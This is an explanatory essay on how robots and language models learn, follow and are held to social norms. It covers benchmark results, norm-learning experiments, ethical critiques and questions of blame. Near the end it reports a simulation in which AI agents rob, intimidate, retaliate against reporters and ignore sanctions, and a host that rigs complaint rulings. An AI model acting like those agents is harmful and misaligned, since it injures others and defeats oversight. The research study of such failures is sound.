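| How they queue | The queue zigzags away from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
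| Who gets what | Each shirt colour has its own door | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All 50 rules | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

Four smaller models succeeded in 0% to 3.3% of runs. These are the newest models with published scores on this test, but stronger ones have come out since, so the table may understate what AI can do now.

The tasks themselves were easy for the models. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% for reaching its goals when norm breaches weren't counted. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when it was told the rule, so most of its failures came from not having worked the rule out. What the models did learn carried over fairly well to unfamiliar places, where Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of runs.

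The 88.0% that Li and colleagues report for people isn't comparable with these figures, because it counts only the best performance on each rule. They recruited 50 people to try two rules each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each rule, and they counted the best performance because they wanted to show that the rules were learnable. The average person's score could be anywhere from 22%, if only one in four succeeded on each rule that anyone learned, to about 88%, if all four tended to succeed on the same rules. Claude Opus 5 may therefore be well below or well above the average person at this.

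### Learning the hard way

People and models seemed to learn differently. Most of the human participants said they learned mainly by watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own mistakes. The models' guesses improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after someone else broke it, and hardly at all after they watched people follow it. A care robot that learned this way would probably have to park in front of someone's armchair before it learned not to.

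The test's design may partly explain this. The text prompt reported each red cross the model itself received and kept a record of those turns, but another character's red cross appeared only in the picture. A model that handles text better than images would therefore have learned more from its own mistakes, however well it reasoned about other people. The design doesn't explain why the models learned so little from watching people follow the rule, since the prompt gave everyone's positions in words.

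The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the rule and getting red crosses for it. They also tended to add rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more, and 43% of the rules in its final guesses were made up. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required route to the exit and several areas to keep out of.

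These invented norms may have done as little harm in the café as the three-year-olds' imaginary rule about snail shells. But the harm would add up in a nursing home, where a robot that treated half the common room as off limits couldn't serve the people sitting there.

Li and colleagues used a different kind of program, one that learns by trial and error from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. They trained a separate program on each rule for a million steps. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, one version always reached its goals in the café. Adding the penalties mainly taught it to do nothing. It spent more than half of its turns waiting, its score for reaching goals fell to 10.7%, and its rate of success without a breach was only 8.0%.

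To see whether training could fix the language models instead, the researchers trained a small one, Qwen3-VL-4B, which has about four billion weights. They used 33 of the rules for training and the other 17 for testing. They rewarded the model for choosing permitted moves, for judging whether other people's moves were permitted, for picking the right rule from a list, or for the first two together. The combined training worked best, raising the model's success rate from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 runs).

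The gain is small, considering how much the model improved at the exercises. Practice at judging other people's moves, for example, raised its accuracy on rules it hadn't trained on from 53.4% to 79.9%. But in the café, the trained models still hardly changed their guesses in response to what other people did. They had learned to answer questions about evidence but not to use it unprompted. It is unclear whether a much larger model would respond better to the same training.

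### What a newcomer can learn from ten cups of tea

Bayes' theorem shows how much a newcomer could get from watching alone. Suppose the robot suspects that the residents have a rule against taking tea into the television corner. If they do, somebody objects to a breach with probability *s*, and lets it pass with probability 1 − *s*. If there is no such rule, nobody ever objects. Each time the robot sees a cup go into the corner without complaint, it should multiply the odds that the rule exists by 1 − *s*. After *n* such cups,

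new odds = (1 − s)ⁿ × old odds.

If people object to 30% of breaches, ten cups that nobody objects to cut the odds that the rule exists to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of what they were. A robot that began 90% sure of the rule (odds of 9 to 1) would end up about 20% sure.

An objection is much stronger evidence. Say that people complain about acceptable behaviour 1% of the time, because they are tired or have misunderstood. A single complaint then multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.01, or 30, enough to cancel out the evidence from nine unpunished cups. So it made sense for the models in the café to give sanctions a lot of weight, but they gave too much weight to who received them, because a red cross is equally good evidence about the rule whoever gets it.

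A robot can also learn a rule without seeing anyone show disapproval, by watching people keep the rule when they would otherwise have had a reason to break it. Suppose that without a rule, somebody would take the empty armchair on one afternoon in five. The chance that it stays empty for ten afternoons in a row is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the rule exists, the chair is certain to stay empty, so seeing it empty on all ten afternoons raises the odds that the rule exists about ninefold.

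GPT-5.6 Sol fell far short of this standard in one run that Li and colleagues describe. By turn 40, it had inferred a rule that people must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 turns, other characters made 173 such moves without getting a red cross. The model dropped the rule only on turn 96, after one of its own moves got one.

In the café, every breach draws a cross at once, so *s* is 1, and a single deliberate move without a cross should have ruled the belief out. Even if only 30% of breaches drew a cross, 173 moves without one would have reduced the belief's odds by a factor of more than 10²⁶. The belief would have kept at least half of its original odds only if the assumed rate of crosses were below one in 250 breaches.

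The model's poor performance may be partly due to its prompt, which included only the last ten turns. The prompt never contained all 173 moves together, but it still contained about 30 of them at any time.

Inferring rules in a real room is harder than this arithmetic suggests, because an unpunished act counts against a rule only if the rule applied to the person who did it. The residents let the man with a tremor go to the front of the tea queue every day. A robot that counted this as ten unpunished breaches would conclude that there was no rule about queuing. To avoid this mistake, it has to consider the many possible rules that are more specific, such as "everyone queues except him". Language models are good at suggesting such rules, so a sensible design might have the model propose them and ordinary software calculate their probabilities. A 2024 paper by Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan,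 which Li and colleagues cite, already models agents that use Bayesian methods to infer shared rules.

### When the only sanction is silence

In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer who breaks the rule just finds that nobody will talk to it. Real offenders aren't marked with a red cross over their heads either.

Three language models discuss difficult exam questions over several rounds. Two of them know the group's hidden rule and always follow it, while the third, a newcomer, doesn't know it. The rule is one of 48, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, beginning every message with the made-up word "gramblix", or writing "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning with it, which improves its answers. Otherwise, they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more.

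The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a model of about the same size as the one that Li and colleagues trained. Given only a memory of the last ten discussions, it mostly failed to follow the rules, and so did Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, in the same position. Wynn and colleagues therefore added what they call a *normative module*. This is a second model that reads past discussions and rewrites the newcomer's message to fit the group. They tried four versions:

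- *direct edit* rewrites the message to match the style of past discussions, without ever stating a rule;
- *infer and edit* first writes down what the rule seems to be, then applies it;
- *contrastive* compares messages that the group accepted with those that it met with silence;
- *theory of mind* keeps notes on what each member of the group seems to believe and expect.

The module that never wrote out a rule did best, with messages that followed the norm about 61% of the time. Writing out the rule first worked well only with a fairly large model. Infer and edit, which takes this approach, followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B but 12% with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. A wrong description of the rule is worse than none because the module then applies it to every message.

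Success also depended on the kind of rule. The modules could often add a symbol or a fixed phrase (61% on average), but they succeeded only 17% of the time when a rule required an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice. Language models are known to be bad at counting words, so some of these failures are weak evidence about their ability to pick up norms. A person might work out the rule about "true" and still break it while thinking about the exam question.

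### Copying the habits along with the rule

In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. For example, one might put a star in its messages, while another used the word "velmish". A newcomer with normative competence would learn the rule without copying the habits. But the modules that were better at following the rule also copied more of the habits. One module correctly wrote that messages needed a lightning bolt, but added that they also needed a star and the words "side" and "velmish".

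To test whether the models, like children, would copy less when copying had a drawback, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the limit. In nearly every version, the newcomer then followed the rule less often and got more of the exam questions wrong. With the modules run by Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best, rule-following and exam accuracy both fell by more than half because sonnets used up the available words.

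Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate without working out which behaviour the group enforces. This is a little unfair to the direct-edit module, because its instructions were to make messages consistent with the patterns in past discussions, and the sonnets were one of those patterns. The other three modules had instructions to look for a norm, so their copying is better evidence for the conclusion. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which pay more attention to how the group reacts, copied fewer habits, but still many.

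The modules also had an easy way to tell a rule from a habit. If only one of the two established members uses "velmish" and the group keeps talking to both, the word can't be compulsory. The newcomer could have tested the habits itself by leaving out one at a time and seeing whether the others still replied.

Something similar happens when models choose actions from first-person video. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an extra wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Models chose it about 10% of the time when it was an action from an unrelated video. When it was an action from the scene itself, they chose it 35% of the time in one set of results and 52% in another. Seeing an action apparently made the models more likely to pick it, whether or not it was theirs to do.

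But stronger models may be less prone to mistaking a shared habit for a rule. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as always leaving by the same door. The model never took the habit for the rule, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules. On one of the other two, it misread the characters' habit of pausing after each step as a sign of queueing and giving way.

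That is a much better record than the debate modules had, but the comparison isn't fair. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than any model that ran the modules, it faced only rules it had already mastered, and the red crosses showed it exactly who had done wrong and when. A fairer test would put today's strongest models in the debate group or remove the crosses from the café.

The newcomer could not learn the norms by asking in either setting. In the café it can only move or wait, and the debate group doesn't answer questions from someone who has broken a rule. A care robot can ask a nurse whether the armchair belongs to anyone, and she will probably tell it. It then has to follow a stated rule, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in the café about nine times out of ten. But the robot has to suspect that there is a rule before it can ask about it. In the simulated errands, the models' most common mistake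 without a hint was failing to recognise that a norm applied.

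## Should a robot follow a norm that is unfair, unpopular or dying out?

Suppose the nursing home puts a second robot at its front desk to greet visitors and let them in. The receptionist used to ask people to take off sunglasses, hoods and scarves so she could see who they were, and hardly anyone minded. The robot has learned this custom perfectly. One afternoon a woman in a niqab, a veil that leaves only the eyes showing, comes to see her mother, and the robot politely asks her to uncover her face.

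The robot has correctly identified its community's norm and insulted a visitor by following it. Some philosophers of technology use cases like this to argue that a norm describes only what a group expects, and that groups have expected terrible things. They think research on norm-compliant robots widely assumes that norms describe good behaviour. They don't want engineers to give up on such robots, but they see six ways that following a norm can go wrong, besides the chance that robots will change norms.

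### Whose customs, and who chooses them?

The people who choose a robot's norms tend to share a background, and may list their own group's customs without noticing what they have left out. A panel of western European receptionists could easily agree that visitors should show their faces, without thinking of women who wear a niqab. People from other backgrounds notice such assumptions sooner. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) describes community sessions in which one participant asked why robots are always white and whether their eyes follow white or Western norms. Another asked whether a robot's voice was gendered or racialised.

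Robots and humans can both be ignorant of a norm, and a robot's list of norms is easier to correct than a receptionist's habits. But correcting ignorance doesn't resolve a conflict between two groups' norms. For example, the staff of a building with a robot receptionist may expect people to show their faces when they enter, while a visitor's community expects her to keep hers covered in front of men outside her family. With more data, the robot would know about the conflict but still not know what to do. Using a robot also complicates the situation, since the visitor may not mind uncovering in front of a machine but care very much who watches the recording.

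It helps to ask what the custom is for. Arnold and Scheutz write about the "spirit of norms", the often unstated criteria for following a norm as circumstances change. The receptionist presumably wanted to know who was in the building, and seeing a face is only one way to find out.

If managers or experts choose a robot's norms, they may also be deciding how other people should live. Political philosophers use the term *paternalism* for overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Critics imagine a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, so its users have to avoid swearing. A more serious case would be a robot nurse that told patients to lose weight when they hadn't asked for advice.

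Experts can also misjudge what people like. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) reviews evidence that breaking a minor norm can make people feel more included in a group, and that people tolerate crass humour more from robots than from humans.

A rule that protects other people isn't paternalistic, however, so paternalism isn't what is wrong with the front desk custom, which exists for the residents' safety. Following a norm also differs from making others follow it. A robot that never swears imposes nothing on anybody, while one that won't listen to people who swear does. The robot at the front desk has no face to uncover, so it can only enforce the custom. Many of the critics' examples become less worrying if the robot follows norms itself but doesn't enforce them on other people. The drawback is that it would then give up the role in enforcement that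 the Knight essay argues AI agents should play.

Users could choose the norms themselves, but they may disagree. If 51 of 100 visitors want a rule and 49 don't, a robot that follows the vote will seem rude to nearly half of them. Large majorities can choose worse norms. White Americans generally endorsed racial segregation for much of the country's history, and a robot that followed their vote would have enforced it. Requiring a bigger majority would prevent narrow wins, but it would favour customs that people support only because nobody questions them. John Stuart Mill called such ideas "dead dogma". The critics put the handshake in this category because it spreads germs and obliges people to touch strangers.

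A group can often avoid a vote by taking turns. With the television rota, residents who like wrestling get their evening even if most of the room would vote for the news. A robot could run many such rotas without getting bored or playing favourites. But turns only suit preferences that people can satisfy at different times, and the home has to respect a visitor's religion on every visit.

### Rules that most people privately dislike

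A norm can survive even when most of a group privately dislikes it, because members systematically misjudge what the others think, which is called *pluralistic ignorance*. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who described it in 1924. His student Daniel Katz found an early case among white members of American college fraternities. Most said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed most other members did, and they consistently voted to keep minorities out.

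The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman saw the same pattern in surveys of white Americans from the last years of legal segregation. McCallister's *Pluralistic Ignorance* reports that about 20% supported segregation, but close to half thought most people did. In the Deep South, 32% supported it and 61% thought the majority did. McCallister writes for marketers and gives these figures second-hand, so they may not be exact. But Sniderman and Tetlock also wrote in 1986 that Americans exaggerated support for strict segregation, often by a factor of two or more. In a passage quoted in the blog post *20 June 2022*, they add that racially intolerant people overestimated how many others agreed with them, while tolerant people underestimated how many shared their views.

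The evidence on student drinking is more detailed. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reviews a survey in which almost two thirds of students thought it was fine to get drunk occasionally if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% held a more permissive view, but over 60% thought the general attitude on campus was more permissive. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students, on average, rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student was. Over time, the men's own attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined.

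More recent surveys show similar gaps. JBHE's *Study Finds Americans Are Underestimating the Country’s Overall Support for Diversity* (2025) describes a study in which Americans' average support for a set of pro-diversity statements was 82%, but they guessed 55%. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) suggest that the news contributes to such mistakes if it often covers discrimination and rarely covers support for inclusion. Nautilus cites a 2019 poll in which 74% of Democrats said they would be comfortable with a woman as president, but 33% thought their neighbours would be.

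Some of these gaps may not be mistakes. Many Democrats have Republican neighbours and may have judged those neighbours' views correctly. People may also be less frank with interviewers about their own opinions than about other people's, to make themselves look better, which would produce the same pattern without any pluralistic ignorance.

An experiment by Schroeder and Prentice partly answers this second doubt, because it measured behaviour. In their first weeks at Princeton, 452 students watched a short video about drinking and discussed it in groups for 20 minutes. Half the groups talked about how to make responsible decisions. The others learned that students overestimate each other's comfort with drinking, and talked about why. Four to six months later, the researchers followed up with 143 of the students. Those who had heard about the misperception reported 3.10 drinks a week, compared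 with 5.05 for the rest.

The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.05). It also depends on students reporting their drinking honestly. Oddly, the students who had heard about the misperception didn't estimate the average student's comfort to be any lower than the others did. Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion weakened the pressure to live up to the norm, perhaps because students now knew that not everyone supported it.

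In a community like this, a robot could learn the norm correctly and still do something that most people don't want. The critics add that the robot's compliance would look like further support for the norm, which could make private dissenters feel even more alone. It is uncertain whether people take a machine's behaviour as evidence of what their neighbours think, because the experiments have shown little about robots changing group norms.

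Learning from sanctions makes the problem worse, because the people who enforce a norm may be unrepresentative. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes prisons where the guards and prisoners with the most hardline views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, so that each group thought itself more hardline than it was. Suppose that five of the home's thirty residents want silence during the evening news and tell off anyone who talks. The other 25 would rather chat but assume that everyone else wants quiet. If ten residents are in the room, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the five is among them is

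1 − (25/30 × 24/29 × … × 16/21) ≈ 89%.

Nearly nine in ten conversations would therefore draw a reprimand. A robot that counted the reprimands but not the people giving them would conclude that this was one of the home's firmest rules, and would miss that they all came from the same five people.

The robot could also ask each resident privately whether they want silence during the news and how many of the others they think want it. If the guesses are far from the actual count, the home could publish the totals and let the residents decide. The guesses could be too high or too low. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, which covers 11 countries, found that people in seven of them underestimated how many others believe climate change is mainly human-caused, by as much as 12 percentage points in Brazil. In the other four, people overestimated it, by 17 points in China. Publishing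 the true figure in those four countries would show people that the belief is less common than they had thought.

### Habits that people have already disowned

A community can agree that a norm is bad and keep following it because that takes less effort. The sociologist Allan Johnson calls such norms *paths of least resistance*. A company's staff may sincerely believe in treating men and women alike and still listen less carefully to female managers. If asked to design robots, they may suggest a masculine voice for the one that gives instructions and a feminine voice for the one that serves coffee. *Who is responsible?* (2025) warns that robots could perpetuate gender norms, which people easily mistake for moral ones.

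The critics think a robot that goes against the habit has problems too, since staff may resent taking instructions from a feminine voice without knowing why. But designers have to choose, and *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends that they ask which norms they want to promote and which to challenge. Avoiding gender altogether is hard. The same work reports that the more human a robot looks, the less gender-neutral people find it, and that facial features make people more likely to assign it a gender. Fiedler, in *What's appropriate?!*, goes beyond neutrality and encourages engineers to build robots that go against stereotypes.

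This seems to me the easiest of the six problems to reduce, at least for voices. The staff would need months to change how they listen, but a robot can change its voice in a second. If the front desk robot and the tea robot swapped voices every week, neither voice would be associated with authority for long. Some visitors might find the swaps confusing, but they would have no pattern to learn.

### Telling reform from rudeness

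People rarely announce that they are dropping a norm. The pandemic advice against handshakes was an exception, and an operator could have updated all its robots the night it was issued. Office dress codes, by contrast, loosened over years, helped by executives such as Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg who wore casual clothes to work. Writers on norms call such people *norm entrepreneurs*, but the term applies only if others follow them, and until then they look like people breaking the rules.

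A robot that is slow to update its norms will keep following one that people are abandoning, and may make that norm seem more widely accepted than it is. If it learned its norms from old children's stories, some could be outdated before it is first used. A robot that updates quickly will treat one visitor's rudeness as evidence that a norm has changed, and will offend the people who still follow it.

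How bad is this trade-off? Suppose the robot drops a norm once *k* visitors in a row have broken it. If each visitor breaks it with probability *b*, independently of the others, the average number of visitors before that happens is

(1 − bᵏ) / (bᵏ(1 − b)).

Say that one visitor in ten breaks a healthy norm, and that half of them break one that is dying:

| Breaches in a row before the robot drops the norm | Visitors before it wrongly drops a healthy norm | Visitors before it drops a dying one |
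|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 |
| 5 | 111,110 | 62 |

With 50 visitors a day, a robot that waits for five breaches would wrongly drop a healthy norm about once in six years, and would usually drop a dying one within a few days. The dilemma therefore nearly disappears for everyday courtesies, but it remains for norms that seldom apply. If a family mourns in the lounge five times a year, and the robot gets one observation each time, even a robot that waits for only three breaches will take almost three years to notice a change. Breaches also come in clusters. If five members of one family don't sign the visitors' book, the robot shouldn't conclude that the custom has ended.

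More fundamentally, counting can't show whether people had good reasons to change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about preferences, the rankings of options that many AI systems learn from. A ranking records what people prefer but not why, so the rejection of slavery looks like any other shift in taste.

A robot can better tell whether a norm is dying if it tracks what people approve of separately from what they do, as Malle and colleagues' notation allows. If more visitors break a norm and fewer people object, the norm is probably dying, but if the objections continue, the visitors may just be rude. The robot should leave other robots out of its count, or they could keep a custom alive by copying one another. It can also stop enforcing a doubtful norm long before it stops following it. A robot that still greets people formally after everyone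 else has relaxed will seem old-fashioned, but it will hold back reform much less than one that corrects people for saying "hi".

### Five answers at the front desk

The robot still needs a way to decide what to do about the woman in the niqab. The simplest is to apply *one fixed standard* to everyone. Fiedler's example is a robot that always speaks German, at a set volume, and addresses everybody as "sir" or "madam". She objects that any such standard reflects the norms of one group. That is true of "everyone must uncover", which applies equally to all visitors but is far harder on some than on others. Written standards can also go wrong in ways their writers didn't foresee. Edelman and colleagues mention AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

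But a fixed standard works better when it demands less. If the robot asked every visitor for a name and the person they had come to see, and never mentioned faces, the woman could walk in like anyone else. The home would be somewhat less secure, because anybody can give a false name.

*Tailoring* means adjusting to each visitor. The robot might exempt women in niqabs and still ask a man to take off his balaclava. To do so, it would have to guess people's religion from their clothes, and it would have no category for someone who covers her face because of a skin condition. Fiedler gives the example of a robot that speaks German to elderly women but assumes that a person of colour speaks English. Even if that assumption were right nine times out of ten, the tenth visitor might be a Berliner who gets addressed in English every week. The robot could instead offer everyone the same choice of languages,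 or of ways to identify themselves, which would keep most of the benefit of tailoring without the stereotyping.

*Co-design* involves the people who will live with the robot in designing it. The critics recommend it, provided that it includes marginalised groups and asks whether people endorse a norm or only go along with it. Inviting people at random won't ensure this. If 2% of visitors wear a niqab, a random panel of 20 will include none of them 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The organisers would have to invite some deliberately, and collect opinions in private so that one woman doesn't have to disagree openly with the other 19 members. Even then, Fiedler warns, a participatory process reflects those who took part. People who are rarely present, such as a daughter who visits twice a year from abroad, would probably be left out.

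*Contractualists* judge a rule by whether everyone it affects could accept it, including people who aren't present. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a rule fails if somebody could reasonably reject it. This differs from voting and from adding up gains and losses. Suppose a rule requires visitors to uncover their faces, and 95 people each gain 1 point of reassurance while five visitors each lose 10 points. The rule wins a vote by 95 to 5, and it wins on total points by 95 to 50. But a contractualist compares individual complaints, and a visitor's loss of 10 points is a stronger reason to reject the rule than another person's loss of 1 point is to reject its absence.

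The residents could in turn reject a rule that let strangers in unchecked. The next step is to look for an arrangement both sides could accept, such as letting the woman show her face to a female member of staff in a side room, away from the camera, or having her mother vouch for her.

Could a robot do the same? Edelman and colleagues favour contractualist models, among other approaches, because these represent people's reasons as well as their choices, but they describe such approaches as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A language model could certainly suggest the side room, but judging what an absent person would accept is harder. The model may know little about what this visitor would mind, and a confident guess on her behalf would again be paternalistic, so it would do better to offer her the options and ask.

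Finally, the designers could set *moral or legal limits* that override local norms. Fiedler cites a framework by Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow with six values: respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. She also describes judging a robot by whether it expands what people can do and be, for example by helping them to be healthier or more playful. Limits like these would have stopped a robot from enforcing segregation, however many people had voted for it. They give less guidance at the front desk, where fairness and privacy favour the visitor but the residents' well-being is a reason for some kind of check.

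The law can support a norm or override it. France has banned face coverings in public places since 2011, so the law there might support a robot that asked a woman to uncover her face. Laws, like norms, can be unfair or out of date, and which public body should write them for robots is a separate question.

The five answers work better together. Firm limits can rule out the worst norms, and an undemanding standard with a few options open to everyone will cover most visitors. Co-design is a good way to choose those options. Contractualist reasoning is most useful for visitors nobody anticipated, preferably with a human receptionist available.

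### If the manager insists

Suppose the manager hears about the incident and tells the robot to go on asking everyone to uncover. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz have proposed five tests for whether a robot should accept an instruction: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether the task would violate any normative principle. The manager's instruction easily passes the first four, so the robot's decision depends on whether asking everyone to uncover would violate a normative principle.

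Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a robot that refuses to comply must give its reasons. If it refuses because of a norm, it should also explain what the norm is for. They argue that users may not override a refusal that protects other people from physical danger, but may override one based on ethics, manners or the law if they understand which norm they are breaking and accept liability for breaking it. They regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they leave the final decision on norms to the person.

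Under this scheme, the manager's view prevails and the visitor has no say. This fits poorly with their argument that an operator shouldn't be able to override a factory worker's safety because the worker, unlike the operator, can't consent to the risk. The woman at the front desk hasn't consented to humiliation either. Insults matter less than injuries, but the scheme would be fairer if the person affected by a norm could also object, and someone other than the manager then made the decision.

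The wording of a refusal matters too. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied responses to unethical commands with 200 online participants. Their results support earlier findings that a robot's reply should be proportionate to the offence but use only some of the ways humans rebuke each other. At the front desk, "I can ask for a name instead" would probably be better received than a lecture on religious freedom.

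Slavkovik and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, and it was only in a video that Jackson and Williams's robot refused to steal. Street robots are a real, if more modest, case of machines that don't follow a local custom. Fiedler points out that traffic rules restrict their sounds to warnings, so a robot without a special permit isn't allowed to say hello to someone it meets on the pavement.

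## Who should set the rules for robots, and who answers when they are broken?

The daughter of the woman who lost her armchair wants an apology. The care robot could give her one immediately, in any language and in an apologetic tone. That probably wouldn't satisfy her, because she wants one from someone who could have prevented the incident and can promise it won't happen again. Could a robot ever be that person?

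### Can a robot answer for what it does?

Malle and Scheutz predicted in 2015 that people would treat robots as moral agents that have some rights and obligations and can be blamed. People would only need to believe that a robot has a system of norms and at least one further ability, such as using moral language or making moral decisions. The robot wouldn't need free will in any deep sense. Malle and Scheutz think most people take free will to mean only the ability to choose and act without much getting in the way, and a robot shows that ability when it uses its knowledge to pursue its goals. The robot also wouldn't need to feel other people's pain, as long as its decisions spared them pain.

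Today's language models may already seem to qualify to anyone who has discussed right and wrong with one. But this is a prediction about how people will behave, and people often treat machines in ways they wouldn't defend. *Robots can be companions, caregivers, collaborators — and social influencers* (Saunderson, 2021) describes experiments at Stanford University in the 1990s in which people used a computer and then gave feedback on it. They were far more critical when they typed the feedback on another computer across the room, as if to spare the first one's feelings, though presumably few of them would have said it had feelings.

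Saunderson, who studies robots, holds people answerable rather than robots. He calls a robot "a tool, wielded by a person (however far removed)" and warns against blaming machines for decisions that people made.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we ask what blame is for. Malle and Scheutz regard blame as a form of teaching that gives offenders reasons not to repeat what they did. On that view, it makes sense to scold a robot that can learn from it, just as people scold dogs. But when a dog eats the neighbour's dinner, the neighbour expects the owner to apologise and replace the meal. Likewise, the woman in the common room can correct the robot herself, but the nursing home still owes her daughter an apology.

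On the tool view, some person must answer for the armchair, but the daughter still doesn't know which one. The person holding a hammer controls what it does, whereas several parties shape what a care robot does, and each can blame the others. These are the company that trained its language model, the manufacturer, the nursing home, and the staff and residents who have corrected it.

### Dividing the blame

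People blame robots in real situations as well as imaginary ones. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, a humanoid robot called Robovie misjudged students' performance in a game, which cost each of them a $20 prize. Of the 40 students, 65% held the robot at least partly accountable. They held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine.

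When a human and a machine share control, people may blame the human more than is fair. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with one human driver and one automated driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less.

Remote workers often supervise delivery robots. If a robot misjudges a crossing and its supervisor fails to step in, the public may blame the supervisor more than the company that designed the arrangement. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position *moral crumple zones*, after the parts of a car that absorb the impact of a crash.

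Neither experiment concerned manners, and neither shows how people would divide blame between a robot, its operator and its maker. Malle and Scheutz's account of blame suggests how they might. People consider what each party caused, what it intended, and what it should and could have done differently. Take three versions of the armchair incident:

- Nobody had told the robot about the chair. The manufacturer couldn't have known about it but the nursing home could, so most of the blame goes to the home.
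- A nurse told the robot on Monday, and it parked there again on Tuesday. Now the manufacturer has more to explain.
- Another resident sent the robot there to annoy her. He is to blame, although a better robot might have refused.

Researchers could test this by asking people to read the three stories and divide 100 points of blame in each. If the robot's share stayed the same, people would be blaming the most visible party rather than whoever could have prevented the breach.

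The robot's account could help settle who was at fault. Malle and Scheutz point out that people expect reasons for a deliberate breach and causes for an accidental one. "Nobody told me the chair was taken" points towards the nursing home, and "my wheel jammed" towards the manufacturer or whoever maintains the robot. But the reason a language model gives may not be the real one, so the robot's logs would be better evidence.

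### Sanctions that change nothing

Blame can teach a robot only if it affects something that controls the robot's behaviour. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, show what can happen when it doesn't. They put ten AI agents in a simulated town where the agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate and rob each other or set fire to buildings. All ten used the same Grok model, chosen because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and if a report was proven, the offender lost some Influence, a score that affected its pay.

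Over ten runs, one agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. In 49 of the 57 cases, the sanctioned agent committed another crime afterward, usually within one simulated hour, on its next turn. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

Anchor's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The sanctions therefore punished Anchor for following its instructions, which nobody changed. A pedestrian who scolds a delivery robot for cutting in front of her may also be punishing it for doing what it was programmed to do, if its software rewards it mainly for arriving on time.

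The penalties may also have been too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence and that a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so even when every genuine report led to a penalty, the expected loss was

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points.

Intimidation was still profitable, and would have remained so unless agents reported more than 80/210, or about 38%, of cases. When proof depended on witnesses, fewer than half of intimidation reports succeeded, which raised the threshold to 78%. A human weighing the gains and losses might also have continued to intimidate others.

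The other nine agents may have been more responsive. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record of every action made proof certain. The evidence is thin, with only five runs of each kind, and the prompt also told agents in the second group that reported crimes were always proven. Still, the results suggest that sanctions can influence an AI agent whose instructions give it something to lose. Hyland-Wood and colleagues reasonably conclude that a sanction may not change an agent's behaviour if it doesn't change the agent's prompt.

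People's disapproval could change a real robot's behavior in several ways. The robot could store a correction in its memory, which is quick but gives anyone who speaks to it some control over it. The operator could change its settings, or the manufacturer could retrain the model, which takes longer but can correct every copy. Fines and lost customers give the company a reason to change the robot, as the complaints about the pile-up in Lincoln Park did.

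For small breaches, somebody has to create a way for the operator to learn when its robot has offended people. A delivery robot could count how often people say "excuse me" to it or step into the road to get past, and the city could require its operator to publish the rate per thousand kilometres. The robot could also count scowls, at least if it could recognise them without identifying the people scowling.

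Engineers can also prevent some breaches instead of punishing them. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues had software refuse every attempted crime, no crimes took place in any run. But the software has to cover every harmful action. In one run, it allowed a limited number of each crime, and the agents reached the limit on intimidation and moved on to punching. This approach suits rules a program can check, such as speed limits and no-go areas, but not rules against rudeness. The researchers acknowledge that their software could not tell whether a message it allowed was hostile or misleading.

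### Who judges the complaint?

An operator that investigates complaints about its own robots has a conflict of interest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also simulated this arrangement. They divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform, kept the only log and ruled on every report. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then scripted the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 false reports it filed against innocent agents in the other two organisations.

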